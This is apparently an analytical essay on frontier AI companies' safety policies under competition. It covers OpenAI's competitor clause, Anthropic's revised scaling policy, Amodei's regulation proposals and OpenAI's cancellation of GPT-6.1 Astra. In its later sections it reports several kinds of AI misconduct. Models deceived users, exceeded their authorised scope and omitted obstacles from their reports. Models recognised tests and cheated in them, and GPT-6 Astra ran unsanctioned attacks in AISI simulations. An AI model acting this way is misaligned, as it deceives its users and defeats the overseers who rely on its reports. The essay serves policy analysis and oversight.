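The condition that OpenAI's safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's sounds demanding, but it allows large cuts. Suppose that an attacker tries both companies' models, and each company's safeguards work independently of the other's. The rival blocks a share *b* of attempts and OpenAI blocks a share *s*. The attacker gets help from at least one model with probability

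1 − *bs*.

If the rival blocks half of all attempts and OpenAI blocks 95 per cent, an attacker who tries both systems succeeds 52.5 per cent of the time. OpenAI could lower its rate to 60 per cent and still be more protective than the rival, but the attacker would then succeed 70 per cent of the time.

| Attempts the rival blocks (*b*) | Attacker's success when OpenAI blocks 95% | Attacker's success when OpenAI blocks 60% |
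|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 81% | 88% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 70% |

Relaxing the safeguards adds no risk only in the top row, where the rival's model helps everyone anyway. In the other rows, protection depends on the condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase. OpenAI does not define "meaningfully", and its own leaders judge whether the condition holds. If several companies adopted clauses like this and interpreted that word loosely, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful competitor.

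OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the clause in public. In August 2026, when it could not rule out a Critical cybersecurity rating for Astra, OpenAI tightened its security and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. Its announcement did not mention competitors' safeguards. This is mild evidence that OpenAI does not treat the clause as a general exemption from its commitments, though perhaps no rival had met the clause's condition. In May, OpenAI had published a separate document on new legal requirements and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The rewrite of the framework it announced in August could change or remove the clause.

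### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic had made a stricter promise that did not depend on what anyone else did. The policy defined levels of ability and the protections each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level.

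On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced it. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explained that the danger to society depends on all developers together. It said that if a careful company paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

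The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing protections against its models helping with known chemical and biological weapons. For AI that could dramatically speed up AI research, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that using or stealing its models would not make it much easier to cause a catastrophe, even for teams backed by leading states. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard alone, but its own plans for such AI include ambitious security research, detailed logs of AI development and an outside review of its risk report.

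Anthropic also set rules for using the competition argument. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it thinks the industry's AI systems pose a high risk, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk, it must use the report to compare its models and protections with rivals' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. It must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Ordinarily the chief executive and another senior official approve the report. If this argument is a major part of the justification, the report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to protect its public mission.

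In an appendix, Anthropic promises to delay development and release in two situations, both involving models that can greatly accelerate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it will wait if necessary to match their safety. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is the situation most likely to tempt a company to rush.

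The promise to match careful competitors is a form of conditional cooperation that could slow a race, but it no longer applies if even one competitor is careless. If each of four rivals independently had an 80 per cent chance of providing evidence that it was being careful, the chance that all four would do so would be only 41 per cent.

### Was the old promise worth keeping?

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee's personal defence of the change, points out that earlier versions already said the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. On this view, readers had mistaken a revisable policy for a binding one, and the new text is more honest.

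Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepted part of this. He thought it showed more integrity to break a commitment openly than to do so silently later. But he also thought Anthropic had given up something very good for safety, its reluctance to break even softly binding commitments. "From this point, there are no commitments, only statements of intent," he concluded. That goes a little too far, given the two promises to delay and the rules on approval. It is fair about the central promise, because an employee who is told "our rivals won't wait" can no longer reply that the company promised to pause regardless.

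Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought it should (Anthropic (2026)), but the clarification does not require it to. It also let the trust request an outside review of a Risk Report. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps the promises about competitors but no longer gives the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees receive them, and the others get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. Fewer employees can now check everything the company relies on when it compares itself with rivals.

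According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 report assessed both the total risk from its models and the risk they add to what other companies' models already pose. Assessing added risk doesn't mean Anthropic relied on that comparison to justify a release. The trust had not requested an outside review.

### Who has to prove what about rivals

OpenAI's policy sets a requirement that the company can relax only if it has proof about a rival, while Anthropic's promise to delay doesn't apply until the company has proof about its rivals.

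| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Safeguards must sufficiently reduce severe risk | The company follows its own plans and recommends more for the industry |
| Evidence about rivals | Needed to relax safeguards | Needed before a promised delay applies |
| If the evidence is unclear | The requirement stands | No duty to delay |
| Approval | Chief executive or designate | Board and trust, if the comparison plays a major role |
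| Disclosure | The adjustment, and information showing that safeguards remain stronger | The comparison, its role in the decision and efforts to promote regulation |

The row on unclear evidence matters most because companies rarely know exactly how far their rivals have got. A vague appeal to competition is not enough under OpenAI's text, whereas Anthropic's lets executives go ahead without proving anything about competitors if they judge that the benefits justify the risks. OpenAI's clause restricts the competition argument more on paper, although the advisory group can also consider rivals in another way, which weakens the restriction. Anthropic's policy accepts the argument in advance, but executives are asked to justify each major use of it, and the procedure for approving and explaining decisions that rest heavily on rivals' behaviour is stronger than OpenAI's.

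Google DeepMind said in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This reservation was more general than OpenAI's and had no comparable conditions. When it announced its September 2025 update, Google DeepMind emphasised stricter risk assessment and said it applied protections before a model reached its danger thresholds. In April 2026 it added another set of capability levels to track.

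### Amodei's argument for common rules

If a company would fall too far behind its rivals by being careful alone, it has a strong reason to want rules that bind everyone. Anthropic had moved in this direction by June 2026, arguing in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that state laws requiring companies to publish their safety practices were no longer enough. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposed requiring companies to test the most capable models for catastrophic risks, engage outside evaluators and answer to the government.

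Dario Amodei took the argument further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face break-in also alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents might take over the whole internet.

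He proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside every leading company to check its safety practices, report incidents and assess how it trains models. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made agreement difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and asked governments to require the same of its competitors.

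Amodei still thought the proposals to pause AI in 2023 had made little sense, because developers would not have known what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant extent, so studying them to prevent those dangers would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from the models of 2026, and that an extra year or two spent on that work could greatly reduce the danger.

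His question is a good test for any delay, but the answer is different for many staff objections. Google's reviewers in March 2023 thought Bard was not ready, and Google could have used a few more weeks to reduce Bard's dangerous advice about diving. The reviewers were not asking for time to study superintelligence, so Amodei's view of 2023 is no defence of that launch. His question would still count against a delay with no planned work.

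In November, Amodei outlined legislation based on his proposals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced development. *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l’IA* (Puel, 2026) reports that he also asked Congress to impose the kind of brake that Anthropic had just applied to itself.

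### What Anthropic did alone

Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's files from theft and improve its alignment work. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

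Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable. The rule slows the cycle in which AI builds better AI, but it does not guarantee staff 14 days to test a model before its public release.

| Step | Binds Anthropic now? | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, and work with them has begun | Legislation, to bind competitors |
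| Six-week delay to pretraining | Yes, for one model | Nothing |
| 14-day wait before using a new model for research | Yes, as an experiment | Legislation, to become a common speed limit |
| Common limits on progress in democracies | No | Other companies and governments |
| Coordination with China | No | Both governments |

In February, Anthropic said it could not promise to match the highest standards while others raced ahead, yet it then delayed training for six weeks with those others close behind. The two positions are consistent if a company can bear one delay of known length but cannot risk an open-ended pause. However, an executive who says a four-week delay is impossible now has to explain why Anthropic could delay for six. The comparison is imperfect because delaying training does not keep a finished product from customers, though it will probably delay the next one.

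### The reaction to Amodei's proposals

In September, Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's first essay, according to Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Amodei wrote that the White House advocated similar steps across the industry in its Accord on Super Intelligence. Earlier in the year, OpenAI and Anthropic had both posted messages supporting their employees' open letter on pacing (Fist and Khan, in *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*). But a common rule is easier to support before anyone has drafted it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the legislative proposals of November met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

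Dave Karpf objects to letting AI companies design their own oversight. He believes Amodei's concern is sincere but secondary to his commercial ambitions, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. (The company's shares began trading on 19 November, less than two weeks before the second essay.) In his view, the proposals all benefit Anthropic because they would require competitors to adopt its existing practices. He thinks Anthropic would revise them if they got in its way.

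Karpf is also sceptical of the evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replied that bank supervisors are there because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at about $400,000 a year, and argued that evaluators earning a fifth as much would eventually apply to join the company they were checking. If Anthropic's investors matched staff salaries, the evaluators would depend on those investors. He compared the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron.

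Karpf is not quite fair in describing Amodei as wanting the industry to regulate itself, because even the September essay called on governments to require evaluators. In November Amodei added that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the new rules. Obeying rules it had helped design would therefore not protect Anthropic from lawsuits. But Karpf's point about pay and dependence stands until a law settles who can choose and dismiss the evaluators.

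Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about liability and about letting states pass stronger laws, but disagrees with him about the "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts good practices and its competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. Amodei admits that this works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls this a bad trade-off, because Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to safety, and the best current practices are still "woefully inadequate". He adds that Anthropic could pursue the race to the top from second place, as Amodei also concedes. If so, a company does not need to be first with every release to influence its rivals, and the case for overruling staff to protect that influence is weak.

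### Which rules reduce the gain from rushing?

A minimum testing period, embedded evaluators and government access before release could each make a hurried launch less attractive. Suppose thorough testing takes six weeks and a company is tempted to do it in one. Each week saved is worth 2 units of profit, so rushing gains 10 units over five weeks. If the public finds out, the company loses 30 units in fines, lawsuits and lost customers. If the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, the expected loss is 3 units and rushing yields a net gain of 7.

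| Rule | Weeks saved by rushing | Profit gained | Expected loss from discovery | Net gain from rushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Four-week minimum test of the final model | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Evaluators who raise the chance of discovery to 50% | 5 | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| Government must have the final model for four weeks | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Government sees an early version, with no required wait | 5 | 10 | 3 | 7 |

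The figures are invented, but they show how each rule works. A minimum testing period limits how much time a company can save by cutting tests short, even if nobody would have found out. The period has to apply to the final version, because otherwise the company could test an early version for a month and then change it before release. Under a four-week minimum, OpenAI could still have launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, but only in a version finished by 15 April, so it would have kept its publicity but lost a month of late improvements.

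A company that adopts this rule alone falls behind its competitors, but none falls behind if all of them must wait the same four weeks, so this is the rule that gains most from legislation. The rule guarantees only time, and a company could spend the four weeks repeating easy tests. A timing rule can also make testing worse, as Anthropic found when its first policy required evaluations every three months. Teams favoured frequent tests over thorough ones, and in 2024 the company extended the interval to six months.

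Embedded evaluators make discovery more likely, but this reduces the gain from rushing only if discovery brings a large loss. With a 50 per cent chance of discovery, a company breaks even on rushing when the loss is 20 units. If the loss is only 10, it still gains 5 units on average by rushing. This is one reason liability matters to the proposal. Evaluators who may report only to the chief executive, or whom the company can dismiss at will, might not raise the chance of discovery.

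Continuous access could still reveal much more than an ordinary outside review. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, it saw five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). Evaluators who work inside the company could also notice problems that nobody had thought to ask about. They could watch how staff use the model in ordinary work and whether executives answer staff objections. Such access matters more now that models can sometimes tell when people are testing them (Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

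Evaluators could also reduce competitive pressure. A company might be willing to delay a release if it knew that its competitors were delaying theirs, and evaluators at each company could confirm this without publishing trade secrets.

Government access reduces the gain from rushing only if the company has to delay its launch while officials test the model. In August OpenAI said it would work with government agencies to test Astra's capabilities. If access is voluntary and the launch date stays fixed, officials may learn of a danger in time to prepare for it, but the company still saves as many weeks by rushing. A government with the power to delay a launch could do more than any evaluator, but it might not use that power, since officials who think nothing matters more than staying ahead of China may be as impatient as the executives.

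For a company in a hurry, the most useful combination would be a minimum testing period that applies to every competitor and evaluators who check that the time went into serious testing. Without evaluators, the company could comply with the rule without testing seriously. The minimum is also needed because evaluators could report that testing had been too short but could not make it longer.

### The antitrust obstacle

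American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, which is a problem for AI companies that want to slow down together. If several agreed to postpone their models, customers would get fewer products and wait longer for them, much as they would with a cartel. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, wrote that the law might prevent a coordinated pause even if the companies could verify it. Amodei expected some forms of coordination to need government support.

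Courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. An article in Lawfare proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance placing good-faith safety research under the rule of reason, and that Congress consider explicit protections. Such guidance would help companies share test results and warn one another about faults. An agreement on launch dates would be harder to defend, because it directly limits what companies offer their customers.

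Even a small legal risk may discourage companies from talking to each other, but it gives an executive little reason to refuse a staff request for more time. A company that decides on its own to delay a model for four weeks has made no agreement with anyone. Companies also make no agreement with each other if they all wait because Congress has set a minimum testing period.

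## When companies held models back despite competition

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch the following month, without waiting for any agreement from its rivals. The decision shows that competition does not always force a company to release a model. It is weaker evidence about other launches, because the strength of the evidence depends on what the company gave up, and the amount a company loses by waiting can change greatly from month to month.

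### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

The Wall Street Journal reported on Monday 28 September that OpenAI had shelved its newest AI model, and OpenAI confirmed it that day. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI regarded as high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond its instructions without checking with the user. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reported that it had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in evaluations of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and reported its actions accurately.

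These faults are worse together, because a user can correct an overstep that the agent admits. If an agent oversteps in 4 per cent of tasks and leaves 20 per cent of those cases out of its report, it hides an overstep in 0.8 per cent of tasks. If both rates rise by half, to 6 and 30 per cent, the share of tasks with a hidden overstep more than doubles, to 1.8 per cent.

OpenAI gave few details. Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said the company had not publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorisation, according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Andrea Baronchelli, a complex systems researcher at City St George's, University of London, said nobody could tell from the published information how likely the model was to cause harm. OpenAI publishes system cards for the advanced models it launches, so the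 public may learn less about a model that failed its tests than about one that passed.

Without the numbers, outsiders can't tell a serious decline from a narrow miss. If a company ran ten tests on two models that behaved identically, the newer one would look worse on about five by chance. Testers need about 1,000 runs of each model to have an 80 per cent chance of telling a 5 per cent failure rate from an 8 per cent one. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests a narrow miss, but Jain mentioned high levels of deception, which suggests something worse.

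Jain described test results, not a dispute between staff and executives, so the case is good evidence that a bad result can stop a launch at OpenAI, but not that an employee's warning can. The staff who objected to GPT-4o's schedule in 2024 had no bad result to show. They complained that they had too little time to test the model.

### What OpenAI risked by waiting

When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, according to Jackson (2026) in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. The news came a day before DevDay, OpenAI's conference for developers, while investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote that the model was supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help.

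But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only that month, then released the GPT-6 Sol and Luna models a week before the cancellation. Customers who stayed still had a very good model. Jackson reported that OpenAI also said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so most of its spending on training probably wasn't wasted.

The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If it would otherwise have launched GPT-6.1 Astra in October, the cancellation delayed customers' upgrade by 17 to 47 days, about as long as the delays at issue in the disputes over Bard and GPT-4o. But Google had no public chatbot in early 2023, so by waiting it risked more than a late upgrade.

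OpenAI kept releasing models in the meantime. On 26 October it published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document for GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the series. The addendum includes tests of whether the model respects warnings and avoids deceiving users. A company with several models nearly ready loses less by holding one back than a company with only one.

### GPT-6 Astra and the British tests

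Sam Altman called GPT-6 Astra OpenAI's "most aligned model ever" after its launch on 3 September, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. An aligned model does what its developers and users intend. OpenAI's evidence included a test it built after the Hugging Face break-in, in which models faced very hard hacking exercises and could try to cheat by attacking the systems around them. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of tests and that Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that, in a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

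The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, got a very different result when it tested Astra before the release. It published its findings on 28 September, the day OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the successor. AISI asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. Astra carried out a full attack on targets outside that task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-5.5 never did so, although AISI gave it fewer tests.

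AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that every action took place in a simulation and that AISI tested the model with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, to measure what it would attempt if nothing intervened. The released product has those classifiers and a monitor that can stop a task, so 29.2 per cent is not the rate to expect from it.

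Constantin reported that Astra often asked for permission before attacking. The only reply it could get was an automatic message telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this message as permission, even after noting that no human had written it. AISI also warned that the model might have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. Robert Kirk, who leads AISI's alignment red team, still found the results concerning because Astra also attacked targets it had said were real.

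When AISI took the ten scenarios most likely to produce attacks and told the model more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope, full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. This may explain part of the conflict with OpenAI's results, since OpenAI had stressed that Astra respected explicit restrictions. AISI's original instructions left more for the model to infer, as instructions to a colleague often do.

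If OpenAI requires each model to behave at least as well as the last, its decision depends on which tests it uses. GPT-6 Astra was an improvement on OpenAI's own tests and GPT-6.1 Astra was a decline, so releasing the first and cancelling the second was consistent with that rule. On AISI's test, however, GPT-6 Astra was itself a decline. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on AISI's alignment tests, so the company had at least some of the institute's results at launch, though perhaps not the final figures. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to the card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

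A company can reasonably release a model that does badly on one test if it does well on many others and the product has extra protection. But the September results make it hard to treat the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra as proof that OpenAI will not release a model that exceeds its authority. They are better evidence that OpenAI acts on the tests it has chosen.

### What changed with GPT-6.2 Astra

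OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost (quoted in Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI lowered the price for developers and tightened the safeguards against cyberattacks. It warned that the safeguards might hinder some legitimate security research (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates*).

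Outside testers had more time before the launch than they had with GPT-4o, enough to find a weakness and test OpenAI's repair. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October. An early version with some of the product's protections turned off rarely refused a set of biological requests that it should have refused. After SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the set. The versions with full protections had refused throughout. SecureBio sent its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

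*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. This resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) devotes a section to it, called "Blocker Deception". The decline may have been much smaller than in GPT-6.1 Astra, but without the results for GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI improved the model until it met its standard or applied the standard less strictly.

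GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when someone was testing it. Mowshowitz argued that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading over time. For example, if a model misbehaves in 8 per cent of real tasks but recognises three tests in four and behaves well in those, testers will measure a rate of 2 per cent. If its successor misbehaves in 16 per cent of real tasks but recognises nine tests in ten, they will measure 1.6 per cent and conclude that it has improved. Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra might have attacked more often in AISI's simulations because it believed nothing in them was real.

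| Model | OpenAI's comparison | Outside result | Decision in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor | More attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's simulations | Released on 3 September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse than GPT-6 Astra on scope and reporting | None cited in the accounts of the cancellation | Cancelled by 28 September |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests, worse at reporting obstacles | SecureBio found weak refusals in an early version, and OpenAI repaired them before the launch | Released on 17 November |

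### Training pauses

OpenAI's pauses in training were in one respect a greater sacrifice than a late launch, because they could also delay every later model. The two-week pause after the Hugging Face break-in covered some of Astra's training, and OpenAI at first resumed only smaller work. It paused larger reinforcement learning runs for longer, restarting the main one on 28 August, and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

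OpenAI also delayed Astra's release because of the model's cyber capability (The Next Web, 2026), but did not say how much money the delays cost. It could afford a two-week pause because it still launched Astra about six weeks after acknowledging that its models were behind the break-in, and marketed it as the most capable model it had widely released.

In late September the Guardian reported that OpenAI had halted training of its latest models amid growing reports of AI agents going rogue. Jackson listed the halt among the company's recent decisions to pause development over concerns like those about GPT-6.1 Astra. If the halt is long, it will test how much delay OpenAI can tolerate better than the August pause did.

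### Claude before ChatGPT

Anthropic made a potentially much more expensive decision in 2022. According to its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it trained the first version of Claude that spring and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. Anthropic began offering Claude more widely the following March. It said the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed by then.

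By waiting, Anthropic gave up a chance to introduce the public to chatbots. For many people, "ChatGPT" came to mean AI. Nobody knows how many of ChatGPT's users Anthropic, then a little-known start-up, would have attracted, or whether it could have afforded to serve them. Anthropic became one of OpenAI's main rivals despite releasing its chatbot later.

Anthropic's reason for waiting also differs from those in the other cases. It worried that releasing Claude would speed up progress in AI, which can happen even if a model is safe for its users. The worry was greatest while Claude was ahead of anything the public could use. Once ChatGPT had set off a race, releasing Claude would add much less to it. This is one of the few cases in which the replacement claim fits well, because a rival had already done most of the harm that Anthropic feared. Anthropic's restraint therefore postponed the race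 by a few months at most.

### Why the companies could wait

OpenAI said it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of a measured decline. That reason is specific and fits what the company did, which was to give up a planned launch and then spend weeks on a successor. A purely commercial explanation would have to explain why OpenAI cancelled this model but released others in the same series. However, OpenAI's stated reason is harder to square with its launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed a decline of its own in reporting obstacles.

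The break-in at Hugging Face probably made the same test results look more serious. Before July, an executive might have dismissed a model's tendency to exceed its instructions as a laboratory curiosity. By September OpenAI's agents had also gained access to Australian government medical data, and OpenAI had apparently waited weeks to tell officials, according to Jackson. The break-in is even more clearly the cause of the August pause, since OpenAI itself linked the two. But if companies hold models back because they fear another incident, they may become less cautious after a year without one.

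Legal pressure could also have favored holding the model back. OpenAI was already defending lawsuits over ChatGPT, and a plaintiff harmed by GPT-6.1 Astra could have shown a jury that the company knew its model was deceptive. A written test result makes a launch legally riskier than a vague complaint in a chat channel. But Jackson did not mention lawsuits among the pressures on OpenAI, so they are at most a plausible contributor.

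Being ahead of rivals explains when the companies held models back better than it explains why they were concerned. OpenAI was selling what it called the world's most intelligent model, and Google had yet to release Gemini 4. OpenAI's lead was not large, because Anthropic was close enough for customers to threaten to leave. In 2022 Anthropic also believed it was ahead of the public models, and it released Claude when that was no longer true. Both companies held back when they could do so without falling obviously behind. Neither case shows what they would do if they were several months behind.

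OpenAI probably didn't hold the model back as a publicity stunt, since doing so would drive away customers and unsettle investors just before a major conference. Jackson pointed out that investors were already responding badly to safety worries, which OpenAI would have known. Some people would still suspect a stunt, as they did with GPT-2, because calling a model too dangerous to release makes it sound powerful. Jackson expected this accusation, but thought many people in AI were sincere about the dangers. Publicity may still have influenced how OpenAI described the decision, since the company explained the model's faults without publishing the scores.

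OpenAI probably held back GPT-6.1 Astra for several of these reasons. Bad test results gave it a reason to stop, the recent break-ins made the possible harm vivid, and GPT-6 Astra was a strong enough product that the company could wait. Competition makes it harder to hold a model back, but it doesn't decide the outcome. An executive with a weaker product would have much more to lose by waiting, and might release the model despite the same test results.

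### Staff who doubt the next decision

Employees were still worried after the cancellation. In November, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates at OpenAI and Anthropic, who said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Researchers and employees with direct knowledge of the issue feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. Some insiders believed researchers could solve the control problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely.

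OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us" and had already delayed pretraining for a recent model to improve security.

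These fears are predictions by anonymous sources and do not establish that executives have overruled anyone about the unreleased models, but the replies do not refute them. OpenAI's requirements "could" slow a release, but employees want to know whether they will when a rival is ahead. Anthropic's point about internal models is correct, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, and it applies to one of the solutions under discussion.

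Companies could reserve their most advanced models for internal use. This would protect the public from some misuse but would not end the race, because a company could use its best model to build the next one faster. Holding back a release would then no longer show that the company had resisted competition. The public also would not see how such models behave, so the company would lose the lessons that iterative deployment is supposed to provide.

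Jackson thought the cancellation was the right decision but that OpenAI should not have been the one to make it. Companies profit from having the best model on the market, and one company's good behaviour does not oblige the others to follow. Anthropic might take advantage of OpenAI's delay, he wrote, and Google, SpaceXAI and Meta had strong incentives to ignore safety concerns while trying to catch up. He wanted governments to be able to assess models and decide whether companies may release them. Barez also called for independent oversight, and Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted enforceable rules led by governments.

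A reader of Jackson's article objected that only the company that created a model can decide not to release it. Requiring government approval need not remove that power, because the company could still withhold a model that officials had cleared. The harder problem is that an extra check also stops some safe products. If a company and a regulator each approve 20 per cent of dangerous models and block 10 per cent of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent, requiring both to approve cuts the share of dangerous models that get through to 4 per cent but raises the share of safe ones blocked to 19 per cent.

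A regulator's review helps less if it relies on the company's own tests, because the regulator will tend to miss the same faults as the company. AISI ran its own tests and found that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task more often than the model it replaced, though the decision to release it remained OpenAI's.
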